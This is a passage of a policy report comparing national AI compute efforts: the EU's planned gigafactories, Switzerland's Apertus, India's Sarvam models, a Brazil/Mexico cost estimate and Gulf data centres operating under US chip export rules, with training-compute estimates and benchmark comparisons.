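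EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and construction should begin that year. The sites have up to 18 months from the signing of contracts to start operating. If the parties sign in mid-2027, the first phase will open around the end of 2028. Nobody has published a firm date for the second phase, but opening it by the end of 2029 would be quick.

### Who may use the sites

The AI gigafactories will serve researchers, public bodies and companies based in the countries that take part in EuroHPC, with a particular focus on start-ups and smaller firms, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The announcement lists training frontier models among their purposes, along with fine-tuning and running models for customers.

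These purposes compete for the same chips. France has promised to order €100 million of computing time from any site on its soil for its public administration, including research and hospitals. Portugal plans to spend up to €200 million on a site at Sines, and EuroHPC would match that, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). At OpenAI's 2025 price, the combined €400 million ($456 million) would rent 40,000 Blackwell chips for about 90 days. So in the first phase, the public share of a large site would pay for a single training run on the whole machine, with no time left for hospitals, universities or small firms. Prices should be lower by 2028, so the same money would buy more computing time, but a government that wanted a frontier model would still have to turn away almost all other users.

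Nokia, the telecoms company Telia and three other firms plan to bid for a gigafactory split between Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a Swedish site they have yet to choose, as Stan reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). Using several sites makes it easier to find power and to share the benefits among the four countries, but would hinder a single large training run.

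### A 90-day run on one site

Suppose that a single lab did get a whole Lot 2 site at its full size, with 100,000 Blackwell chips at 40% utilisation. In 90 days (7.8 million seconds), it could perform

100,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is more than the 10²⁷ reference figure for a 2026 frontier model and about a hundred times Large 4's training compute. With Vera Rubin chips, each equal to about eight H100s, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁷. At only the utilisation estimated for A.X K1, these totals would be about a third as large.

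The site would be competing with the models of its own time, however. Frontier training compute could keep growing about fivefold a year, or slow to 2.5-fold, in line with the computing power of newly sold chips, if the labs stop devoting an ever larger share of chips to their biggest runs. Starting from 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2026, the comparison is:

| Phase of a Lot 2 site | 90-day run, Blackwell | 90-day run, Vera Rubin | Frontier run, slower growth | Frontier run, faster growth |
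| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (40,000 chips, end of 2028) | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁸ | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| Second (100,000 chips, end of 2029) | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10²⁹ |

At the end of 2028, a site with Vera Rubin chips could do a training run 5 to 28 times smaller than the frontier's, and a site with Blackwell chips could do a run 16 to 90 times smaller. The second phase would not close the gap, because frontier runs would have grown at least as much as the site. Running for nine months would triple the compute in each run but would occupy the whole machine for most of a year.

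A shortfall of that size does not by itself imply a lag of several years. Moonshot stayed three to five months behind the frontier with perhaps a fiftieth of the compute of a frontier training run, and Mistral is probably within seven months on a similar amount. Both had a permanent team with enough chips to run experiments all year, which a lab does not get by applying for 90 days on a shared machine. A gigafactory would do more for Europe's position if it guaranteed one or two capable labs a block of chips for several years, even a fifth of the site, than if it gave one lab the whole site once.

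### Arguments over size and speed

The European Commission's main argument is that a shortage of computing power is a major bottleneck that threatens the EU's competitiveness and its autonomy in science and critical industries. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe as AI development accelerates", as McNeil reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). In a June report to the European Parliament, the Commission also said that the EU's five largest cloud providers are all American, which exposes European data and services to decisions made elsewhere.

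The case for the gigafactories is stronger as a way to reduce dependence on American companies than as a way to compete with the leading labs. A site too small to train a frontier model can still run thousands of copies of Large 4 or Kimi K3 for hospitals and ministries, and would keep running them if an American cloud company withdrew its service.

The plan is small for an effort to catch up. If all seven sites reached full size with Blackwell chips, they would hold about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, so Europe's share of world computing power could fall even if all the sites are built as planned. The plan is also slow. xAI says it built the first stage of Colossus, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days in an empty factory. It did not have to coordinate the budgets of 18 governments, but its gas turbines drew complaints, and European permitting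 rules exist partly to prevent such disputes.

Electricity prices and bureaucracy may also put off the private investors who are supposed to provide two-thirds of the money. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to the Commission's June report. Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said that German investors were watching the Sines project but were worried about bureaucracy.

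The chips will still be American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. In the presentation *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, Commission official Ceccarelli (2026) put Europe's dependence on outside suppliers of AI hardware at about 100% and listed export controls among the risks. The call lets sites reserve part of their second-phase purchases for European start-ups. For the remaining chips, according to the announcement *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies. The letters commit the companies to very little and do not bind the US Commerce Department, which decides on export licences.

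## Switzerland and India: models trained on public computing

Switzerland and India each gave a domestic team a few thousand publicly funded chips, and both teams trained language models from scratch. A 2026 frontier run is about 150 times larger than the Swiss team's runs and over a thousand times larger than the Indian team's.

### Apertus

The Swiss federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They trained its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions on Alps, the centre's supercomputer, which has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents nearly every step, so outsiders can estimate the model's cost more precisely than that of most others.

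The larger model is dense and trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team started it on 2,048 chips and later moved it to 4,096. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours. A GH200 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the chips would have performed

6 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The team estimates that training needed 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies 31% utilisation. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives a similar figure, 6.3 × 10²⁴. A frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP is about 150 times larger, or 75 to 370 times across the plausible range of frontier runs.

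The 6 million chip-hours exclude failures, restarts and slow early running. Including these, the team thinks it could repeat the run in 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At the price OpenAI paid for computing in 2025, that would cost about $18 million, and the main run alone about $12 million. The chips would use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as a 300-megawatt site of the kind used for a frontier model uses in 17 hours. The report credits about 100 people, 17 of them in the core team.

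The team used only openly available text and code under permissive licences, and it removed personal information and toxic content. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they want to keep out. The team applied the January 2025 versions of these files to older copies of the web as well, so sites that had opted out recently were also removed from the earlier data. During training, it left about 2% of tokens out of the error calculation, which makes it hard for the model to reproduce a passage word for word. The team wanted a model that complies with the data provisions of the EU's AI Act and that anyone can audit.

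### How far behind Apertus was

The team tested the finished model against open-weight models of the same size, including Qwen 2.5, which was a year old by then, and Llama 3.3, which was nine months old.

| Test (% correct) | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
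| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 47.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Common sense, several languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

According to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimates that Apertus was around two years behind the best American models at launch. Artificialy, a company in Ticino, builds products on Apertus, so he has little reason to understate its performance.

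Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took slightly less training compute than Apertus and came out four months later, yet it roughly matched Grok 4, so a shortage of compute for the final run does not explain the gap. Moonshot had already trained several large models, while Apertus was the Swiss team's first at that scale. The Swiss researchers considered a mixture-of-experts design but had not tested it enough to risk the run on it. They suspect they set the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) too low, but had no time to check. When they tried a faster 8-bit format late in training, throughput rose 26%, but the model's errors jumped after about 300 billion tokens and they had to go back. They had also not yet applied the reinforcement learning that gives other models much of their skill at mathematics and code.

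The data rules probably hurt performance too. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy told Ibrahim that relying on public, verifiable data can slightly reduce quality. Openness alone cannot explain the whole gap, though, because OLMo 2, a fully open American model with less than half as many parameters, scored 77.9 on general knowledge in the same tests.

In July 2026 the team released an update, Apertus 1.5, which can also process images and audio. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A test by the Zurich agency Liip, which tried the model in an assistant that answers residents' questions about the city, is consistent with that. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* reports 15 good answers out of 20, up from 13 for the first version, compared with 19 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 18 for GPT-4o-mini,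 a small OpenAI model from 2024. Twenty questions are too few to rank models that are only two or three answers apart. Apertus 1.5 scored much lower on faithfulness, the extent to which the sources support every part of an answer, with 0.61 against 0.80 for Luna and 0.85 for GPT-4o-mini. Liip has not yet used Apertus in work for clients.

### Confidential translation in Ticino

Ticino's administration works mainly in Italian and has to translate many documents to and from German, French and other languages. Some are sensitive, such as migration files. Staff may use online translators like DeepL, but must first anonymise confidential documents by hand. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) describes a replacement for these translators that runs on chips in the canton's own data centre. Artificialy built it by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, and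 about 100 employees were to test it first.

In the company's benchmark, the small Apertus scored 90% before fine-tuning, slightly behind the 91.4% of Meta's Llama Scout, and 94% after it. CNAS cites this as a national model beating an American one, but the comparison appears to set a fine-tuned Apertus against an unmodified Llama, which would probably also have improved with fine-tuning. The result shows that a model with 8 billion parameters, from a family about two years behind the frontier, can translate official documents well enough for a public administration to adopt it.

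The reason for choosing Apertus over other downloadable models was its full account of its training data, not confidentiality. Artificialy's earlier version of the tool used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and could run just as privately. Rudi Belotti, who runs user support at the canton's computer centre, said that a public administration feels obliged to use ethical software. AI Singapore gave a similar reason for building a version of its Southeast Asian model on Apertus, saying that researchers need to know exactly what went into it. Bajour, a Basel news outlet, runs Apertus locally to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

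### India's chip pool and Sarvam

India hosts 11 of the projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. Its main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, subsidises computing instead of building a national machine. Private cloud companies supply the chips, and the government pays part of the rent for approved start-ups and researchers. By late 2025, the government said the pool held about 38,000 chips at an average subsidised price of 65 rupees (roughly $0.73) an hour. That is a little over a third of what OpenAI paid per H100-equivalent.

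The chips are of several kinds and belong to different companies. Even if they were all H100s in one place, running at 30% utilisation, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or a tenth of the compute used in a frontier run.

The programme's best-known model builder is Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru. In February 2026 it announced two mixture-of-experts models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, and later released their weights. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says it trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on the programme's computing power. According to NVIDIA, Sarvam AI partnered with the cloud company Yotta, and training scaled efficiently across more than 4,096 H100s. Artificial Analysis's *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives the parameter counts, and Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 105B* gives the number of tokens.

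| | Apertus 70B | Sarvam 105B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 106 billion |
| Parameters used on each token | 70 billion | About 10 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 15 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Chips | Up to 4,096 GH200 | About 4,096 H100 |
| Training compute | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Size of a 2026 frontier run by comparison | 150 times larger | 1,400 times larger |

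The Sarvam compute figure, 7 × 10²³ FLOP, is an estimate of pretraining alone (6 × 10 billion × 12 trillion). At 30% utilisation, 4,096 H100s would finish pretraining in a week, at a cost of about $1.4 million at OpenAI's 2025 price or around half a million dollars at the Indian subsidised rate. The final run therefore used very little of the compute a cluster that size provides in a few months, so Sarvam had room for experiments or a much larger model.

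Sarvam's model card, *Sarvam-105B-FP8*, reports that the larger model scores close to frontier models on reasoning and agent tasks. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it 18 points on its Intelligence Index, 36% of the roughly 50 points the best models had reached by January. If the frontier had been rising by about 1.8 points a month, the slower of the two rates used for Korea, it passed 18 in mid-2024, which gives a lag of about a year and a half. The lag may be longer, because the frontier had probably moved past 50 by April and a straight line may not hold that far back.

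The from-scratch models improved on Sarvam's earlier work. Sarvam M, built on a small Mistral model, scored 8, while the smaller 30B from-scratch model scored 12. Sarvam already uses the 30B model in its conversational service, Samvaad, and claims that the larger model gets the best results for its size across 22 Indian languages. A public helpline or a farm advice service in Marathi may need little more than that, though independent tests in those languages would strengthen the case.

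In July Sarvam announced a model with more than a trillion parameters, trained from scratch, at a fifth of the price of global rivals, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. If it resembles DeepSeek's V4-Pro, pretraining would take about 10²⁵ FLOP, or three months on 4,096 H100s. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the Indian government is to receive 1–2% of the company in return for subsidised computing, alongside a $300 million funding round at a $1.5 billion valuation. The stake would be worth $15–30 million at that valuation.

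In November, Bordoloi asked in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (2026) whether India had missed its chance in AI, though he leans optimistic. Offering Chinese models is a sensible business decision for Sarvam, whose customers want the best model they can run in India. It also suggests that Sarvam's own models are not yet good enough for some customers.

### The estimate for Brazil and Mexico

Countries without a machine like Alps would have to buy chips first. Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, estimate that Brazil or Mexico could train a useful model for $8–14 million on H100s. They take DeepSeek-V3 as the template and set the training compute at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume that each H100 performs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers and that utilisation is 55.2%. For a 90-day run (7.8 million seconds),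 their formula gives

3 × 10²⁴ / (7.8 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.552) ≈ 350 chips

At $33,000 per chip, plus 30% for servers and networking, that comes to $15 million, slightly above the study's $13.9 million. Spreading the run over 150 days cuts the number of chips to about 210 and the study's total to $8.4 million. Electricity adds about $0.1 million. Using the older A100 chip, which is cheaper but much slower, raises the total to $19–32 million. The study's total for Brazil is probably too low, because it is almost identical to the total for Mexico even though the study assumes a 16% import duty in Brazil and none in Mexico.

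The utilisation figure matters much more. DeepSeek reported that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100. The study's 350 chips would supply less than 0.8 million hours in 90 days. If a Brazilian team trained as efficiently as DeepSeek, it would need about 1,300 chips and $56 million for a 90-day run, which is more than the $52 million that Malagon and colleagues set as the most such a government could afford. Over 150 days it would need about 780 chips and $33 million. This strengthens their main policy argument, that a country short of money should train for longer.

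The estimate covers only hardware and electricity, not salaries, data, experiments or failed runs, although the country would keep the chips and could reuse them. It also assumes that 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which, according to the study, outperformed every other open-weight model. Switzerland used more than twice that much compute to train Apertus, which is well behind Llama and Qwen. A first-time team in São Paulo should expect a result closer to the Swiss one. A more realistic total for a first model seems to be $50–100 million, including two years of salaries and experiments, though this range is a guess.

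### Usable models and frontier models

Malagon and colleagues want a "strategically sufficient" model, one good enough for education, legal reasoning, administrative work and local languages, rather than one that competes with the leading labs. Such a model has to meet a fixed standard for each task, whereas a frontier model has to keep up with its rivals. Ticino's documents will not become harder to translate when OpenAI releases a better model, so a tool that is good enough today can stay good enough for years. This does not hold for tasks with an opponent, such as defending a network against attackers who use the newest models.

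Local-language data mostly helps a model reach the fixed standard. For a small language, a little text makes a large difference because general web data contains so little of it. Tamil-800M, a model described in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), was trained on 4 billion Tamil tokens, less than a three-thousandth of the number used to train Apertus. A tokenizer designed around English splits words in other scripts into many pieces, which makes each sentence slower and more expensive to process. The developers of Tamil-LLaMA therefore added 16,000 Tamil tokens to the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2, and Sarvam's tokenizer covers all 22 of India's officially listed languages.

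In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia researchers continued pretraining one model on 200 billion tokens and varied the share of Indian-language text. The average score on four Indian-language tests was 63.1 with a 10% share, 64.6 with 20% and 65.6 with 30%. Tripling the Indian-language text from 20 to 60 billion tokens raised the average by 2.5 points, and the second increase added less than the first.

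Text in Tamil or Romansh does little for the skills that frontier tests measure, and much of its factual content also exists in English. About 40% of Apertus's pretraining data was not in English, which left less training compute for the English text and code that raise scores on those tests. This may partly explain why OLMo 2, which focuses on English, scored eight points higher than Apertus on general knowledge in English but slightly lower on the multilingual version.

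Broad language coverage does not guarantee local knowledge either. On the Apertus team's own test of facts about Switzerland, the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model scored 60.2, against 72.7 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The team had identified Swiss sources it could add but did not use them in pretraining. Targeted data from people who know the language seems to work better. The Swiss trade magazine persönlich reports in *Lia Rumantscha* that by October 2026 Apertus had become clearly better at translating into Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, and that the Romansh umbrella organisation said its own translation system had contributed.

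Foreign companies can use such data too. Nvidia plans to publish its synthetic Indian-language text and the software that produced it, which will help both Sarvam and its foreign competitors. A government that mainly wants AI that works well in its own languages may therefore get more from paying for text, translations and tests than for a training run. Few governments have done this. Data projects were only 5% of the new projects CNAS counted in the first half of 2026.

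## The Gulf states: large data centres with American chips

The Swiss and Indian teams had a few thousand chips each. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have oil money, cheap electricity and plans for far larger data centres, so they are the best available test of whether money and electricity are enough to get near the frontier. So far, money and electricity have not been enough. Most of the new capacity with a named customer is for foreign companies, mainly American ones, and the models that Emirati teams train would take a few hours to train at one of these sites.

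### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus's first gigawatt the largest such deployment outside the United States. The developer is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, costs about $30 billion, and G42's partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

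None of the UAE-US AI campus was in regular use by December 2026. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, G42's data-centre company had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them.

G42 has not given a chip count for those buildings, but figures from Saudi Arabia allow an estimate. In EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), 14 megawatts support about 6,000 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip with its share of servers and networking. If Abu Dhabi installs similar chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, then

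200,000 kW / 2.3 kW ≈ 86,000 chips ≈ 215,000 H100-equivalents

This is slightly more than the 200,000 H100s that a 2026 frontier training run needs for three months. At 5 gigawatts, the campus would have about 5.4 million H100-equivalents, three times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. It could also use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

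The full campus may never be built in that form. Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states after American and Israeli air strikes, and in March 2026 the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country and may put some facilities underground, according to Reuters' sources in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). G42 says work is progressing as planned. As with the Nordic-Baltic bid, spreading out the data centres would hinder a single large training run but matter little for serving users.

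### Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, founded the AI company Humain in May 2025. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. Humain is further from those targets than G42 is from its first phase.

Humain planned to open two sites in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 megawatts each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). It is unclear how much of that capacity is running. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that in October the company was still looking for a contractor for a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, though this may be an additional site. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia together had 467 megawatts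 in early 2026.

Two loans that Humain signed in November show how early the build-out is. One provides up to $293 million for chips that would draw about 25 megawatts. The other provides up to $373 million for substations and power lines for up to 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The 25 megawatts would support about 11,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 27,000 H100s, which is somewhat fewer than Mistral bought in March.

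Funding is more limited than the announcements suggest. The Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely less on state funding. Humain is preparing a stock market listing and seeking $2.5 billion from outside investors for data centres.

### Who uses the computing power

Hosted capacity is computing power that stands in a country but runs for foreign companies and their customers. Controlled capacity is the part that the country can assign to its own projects, and only that part counts as national compute. The Gulf plans with named customers are mostly hosted:

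| Project | Size | State in late 2026 | Named users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | First 200 MW in commissioning | OpenAI and its partners, who also plan to serve Emirati institutions |
| Humain's new Nvidia systems | 84 MW | First 14 MW planned for late 2026, the rest for mid-2027 | Unnamed American company, 50 MW; Humain Cloud, 20 MW |
| Humain's data centre for xAI | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 | xAI |
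| Humain's joint venture | 100 MW | Announced in November 2025 | Luma AI, an American video start-up, for all of it |
| Humain's campus on the Red Sea | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction | Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, as first customer |

Fortune (2025) gives the details of the xAI project and describes a plan with Amazon for 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. LexisNexis covers the Luma contract. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) covers the Red Sea site, and Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that Nebius is the site's first customer.

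In the 84-megawatt plan, which has the clearest split, the American customer gets 60% of the power and about two-thirds of the computing speed, because all its chips are the newer Vera Rubin model. Particle.news' *Saudi AI Firm Humain Says Capacity Is Sold Out* quotes Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, as saying that only about 1% of its customers were inside Saudi Arabia. That figure counts customers rather than chips, and the page is an automated summary, so it is weak evidence for an exact number.

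Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary deal to send the UAE up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. G42's share would be up to 100,000 chips a year, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is far more than any programme described so far controls, and enough for a frontier-sized training run every year.

### The models trained by Gulf teams

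Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. The model has 180 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token, so pretraining took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion). That is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, a far smaller gap than Korea or Mistral faces today. Falcon 180B beat Meta's Llama 2 on common tests and fell somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 was then six months old and ChatGPT ten months old, which suggests a lag of six to ten months.

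TII did not keep scaling up at the frontier's pace. For Falcon 3, in December 2024, it pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens with 1,024 H100s, using about a sixth of Falcon 180B's compute. The newer model is much better for its size and runs on cheap hardware. Building it was a reasonable choice for an institute that wants people to use its models, but it wasn't an attempt to reach the frontier.

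The other main developer is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a research university in Abu Dhabi. It built Jais, an Arabic and English model, with G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras in 2023. Jais had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 395 billion tokens, using a supercomputer in California that Cerebras had built for G42. K2-Think was based on Qwen, but K2 Think V2, released in January 2026, uses a 70-billion-parameter base model that MBZUAI trained from scratch. If that model was trained on as many tokens as Apertus, which is the same size, pretraining took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

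Here is what those runs would take on the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, at 40% utilisation:

| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Time on 215,000 H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jais 13B (2023) | 3 × 10²² | 3 minutes |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 6 hours |
| Falcon 3 7B (2024) | 6 × 10²³ | 1 hour |
| K2 Think V2's base model | About 6 × 10²⁴ | 10 hours |
| Reference frontier run (2026) | 10²⁷ | 67 days |

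No team would spread a small model over that many chips, so the times only show scale.

Artificial Analysis gave K2 Think V2 about 24 points on its Intelligence Index, when the best models scored about 50. If the frontier advanced at the slower rate used for Korea, it had passed 24 about 14 months earlier. The UAE's lag has probably not shrunk since Falcon 180B and may have grown, even though the country has gone from having no plans for data centres to planning gigawatts of capacity.

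Saudi Arabia's model, Allam, has 34 billion parameters and specialises in Arabic. It powers the assistant Humain Chat, one of several products Humain now sells alongside its data centres, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Allam may be useful to Saudi ministries and companies, but nobody presents it as a frontier model.

### The conditions on the chips

American export law still applies to a chip after it has left the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, can require a licence to export an advanced chip, re-export it, or transfer it to another user in the same country. In November 2025, BIS approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, equivalent to about 87,500 H100s for each company, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

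In return for access to American chips, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres for Stargate, the venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. G42 had already started to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The terms evidently do not forbid downloading Chinese models, since MBZUAI released its Qwen-based K2-Think four months after the deal.

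In July 2026 Washington eased the rules for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moves the country into an export group for close partners and lets approved users there receive advanced chips without a licence:

| Approved users | Limits |
| --- | --- |
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies, and contractors and grantees of agencies |
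| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No expiry date |

G42 and Core42 must reapply to keep their status unless they become American companies by the April date. Hancock reports that G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, and quotes an analyst, Mohammed Soliman, who thinks outside capital is partly a way to keep access to chips. G42, the UAE's national champion, may therefore have to become an American company to keep buying chips as freely as OpenAI does in Abu Dhabi.

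The exclusion of grantees could also affect model-building. The rule does not make clear whether a government-funded university counts as a grantee. If it does, MBZUAI would need its own approval or would have to use someone else's machines.

Saudi Arabia does not have the same status, so Humain still needs licences. This gives Humain a second reason to seek American customers, because Washington has less cause to refuse chips that an American company will use.

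A further rule took effect on 19 November and reaches every country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so counts for 16,000 units. The limit is therefore

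12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

A Chinese company could still use 750 H100s for 90 days to perform almost 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 took to train. The rule would stop a Gulf data centre from renting out enough compute for a frontier training run, but would still allow enough to train a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. A Brazilian ministry that wanted the 1,300 chips estimated earlier for a first national model would now need Washington's approval, while Microsoft could import the same chips and would only have to report them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Korea, Japan and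 most of Europe are not on the list and can buy without a licence.

The rule also formally repeals a January 2025 regulation, never enforced by the government, that put closed models above 10²⁶ FLOP under export control. The direction of policy has been hard to predict. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the US would refuse to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. The US was therefore considering such sales while holding the UAE to its promise to cut ties.

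### Hiring and partnerships

The Gulf states have few home-grown researchers who have trained large models, so they have tried to recruit them from abroad. MBZUAI hired its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon University, and recruited mostly foreign academics to its faculty. It then opened foundation-model laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris, where it can hire people who will not move to Abu Dhabi. Tareq Amin, who runs Humain, is a former executive of the oil company Aramco.

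Gulf funding attracted good researchers, but not all of them stayed. Several of the main developers of TII's Falcon models left in 2023 to found Adaptive ML, a start-up in Paris. Their departure may help explain why TII never trained a much larger successor, though a change of strategy would also explain it. The war probably makes recruitment harder, especially for jobs beside a site that Iran has threatened to hit.

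Partnership, the other route, has produced useful models, but it leaves part of the capability abroad. Jais depended on Cerebras's chips and engineers, and a laboratory in California is subject to American law. Countries also learn little about training models by hosting data centres. An operator in Abu Dhabi learns to build, power and cool a very large site, which is difficult and valuable, but the tenant's researchers decide what runs on it and keep the results.

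### A step towards independence, or a new dependence

Supporters of the hosting strategy have a good case. The slow parts of a frontier project, such as land, power connections, cooling and permits, will already be in place, and tenants help to pay for them. Tenants also need the Gulf's electricity, which gives the host some bargaining power. If a government negotiated a tenth of the first 200 megawatts for its own researchers, they could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, the low end of the range for a 2026 frontier model. No European programme has an equivalent option before the gigafactories open. In EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, describes AI services as a possible export business, and a country can reasonably want that income whether or not it trains a leading model.

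The first argument against this approach is that Washington decides which Emirati companies may receive chips and for how long, and OpenAI and its partners own the models that will run at Stargate UAE. An order like the one of June 2026, which covered foreign users wherever they were, would cut off an Emirati ministry even if the model were running a few kilometres away. If the government seized the data centre, it would get the chips already there but no new ones, and probably no model it could use. Meanwhile, the state is tying itself more closely to OpenAI, which in November signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investors and energy companies (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing a share in OpenAI's next financing round. A minority stake might pay dividends but would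 not come with the model weights.

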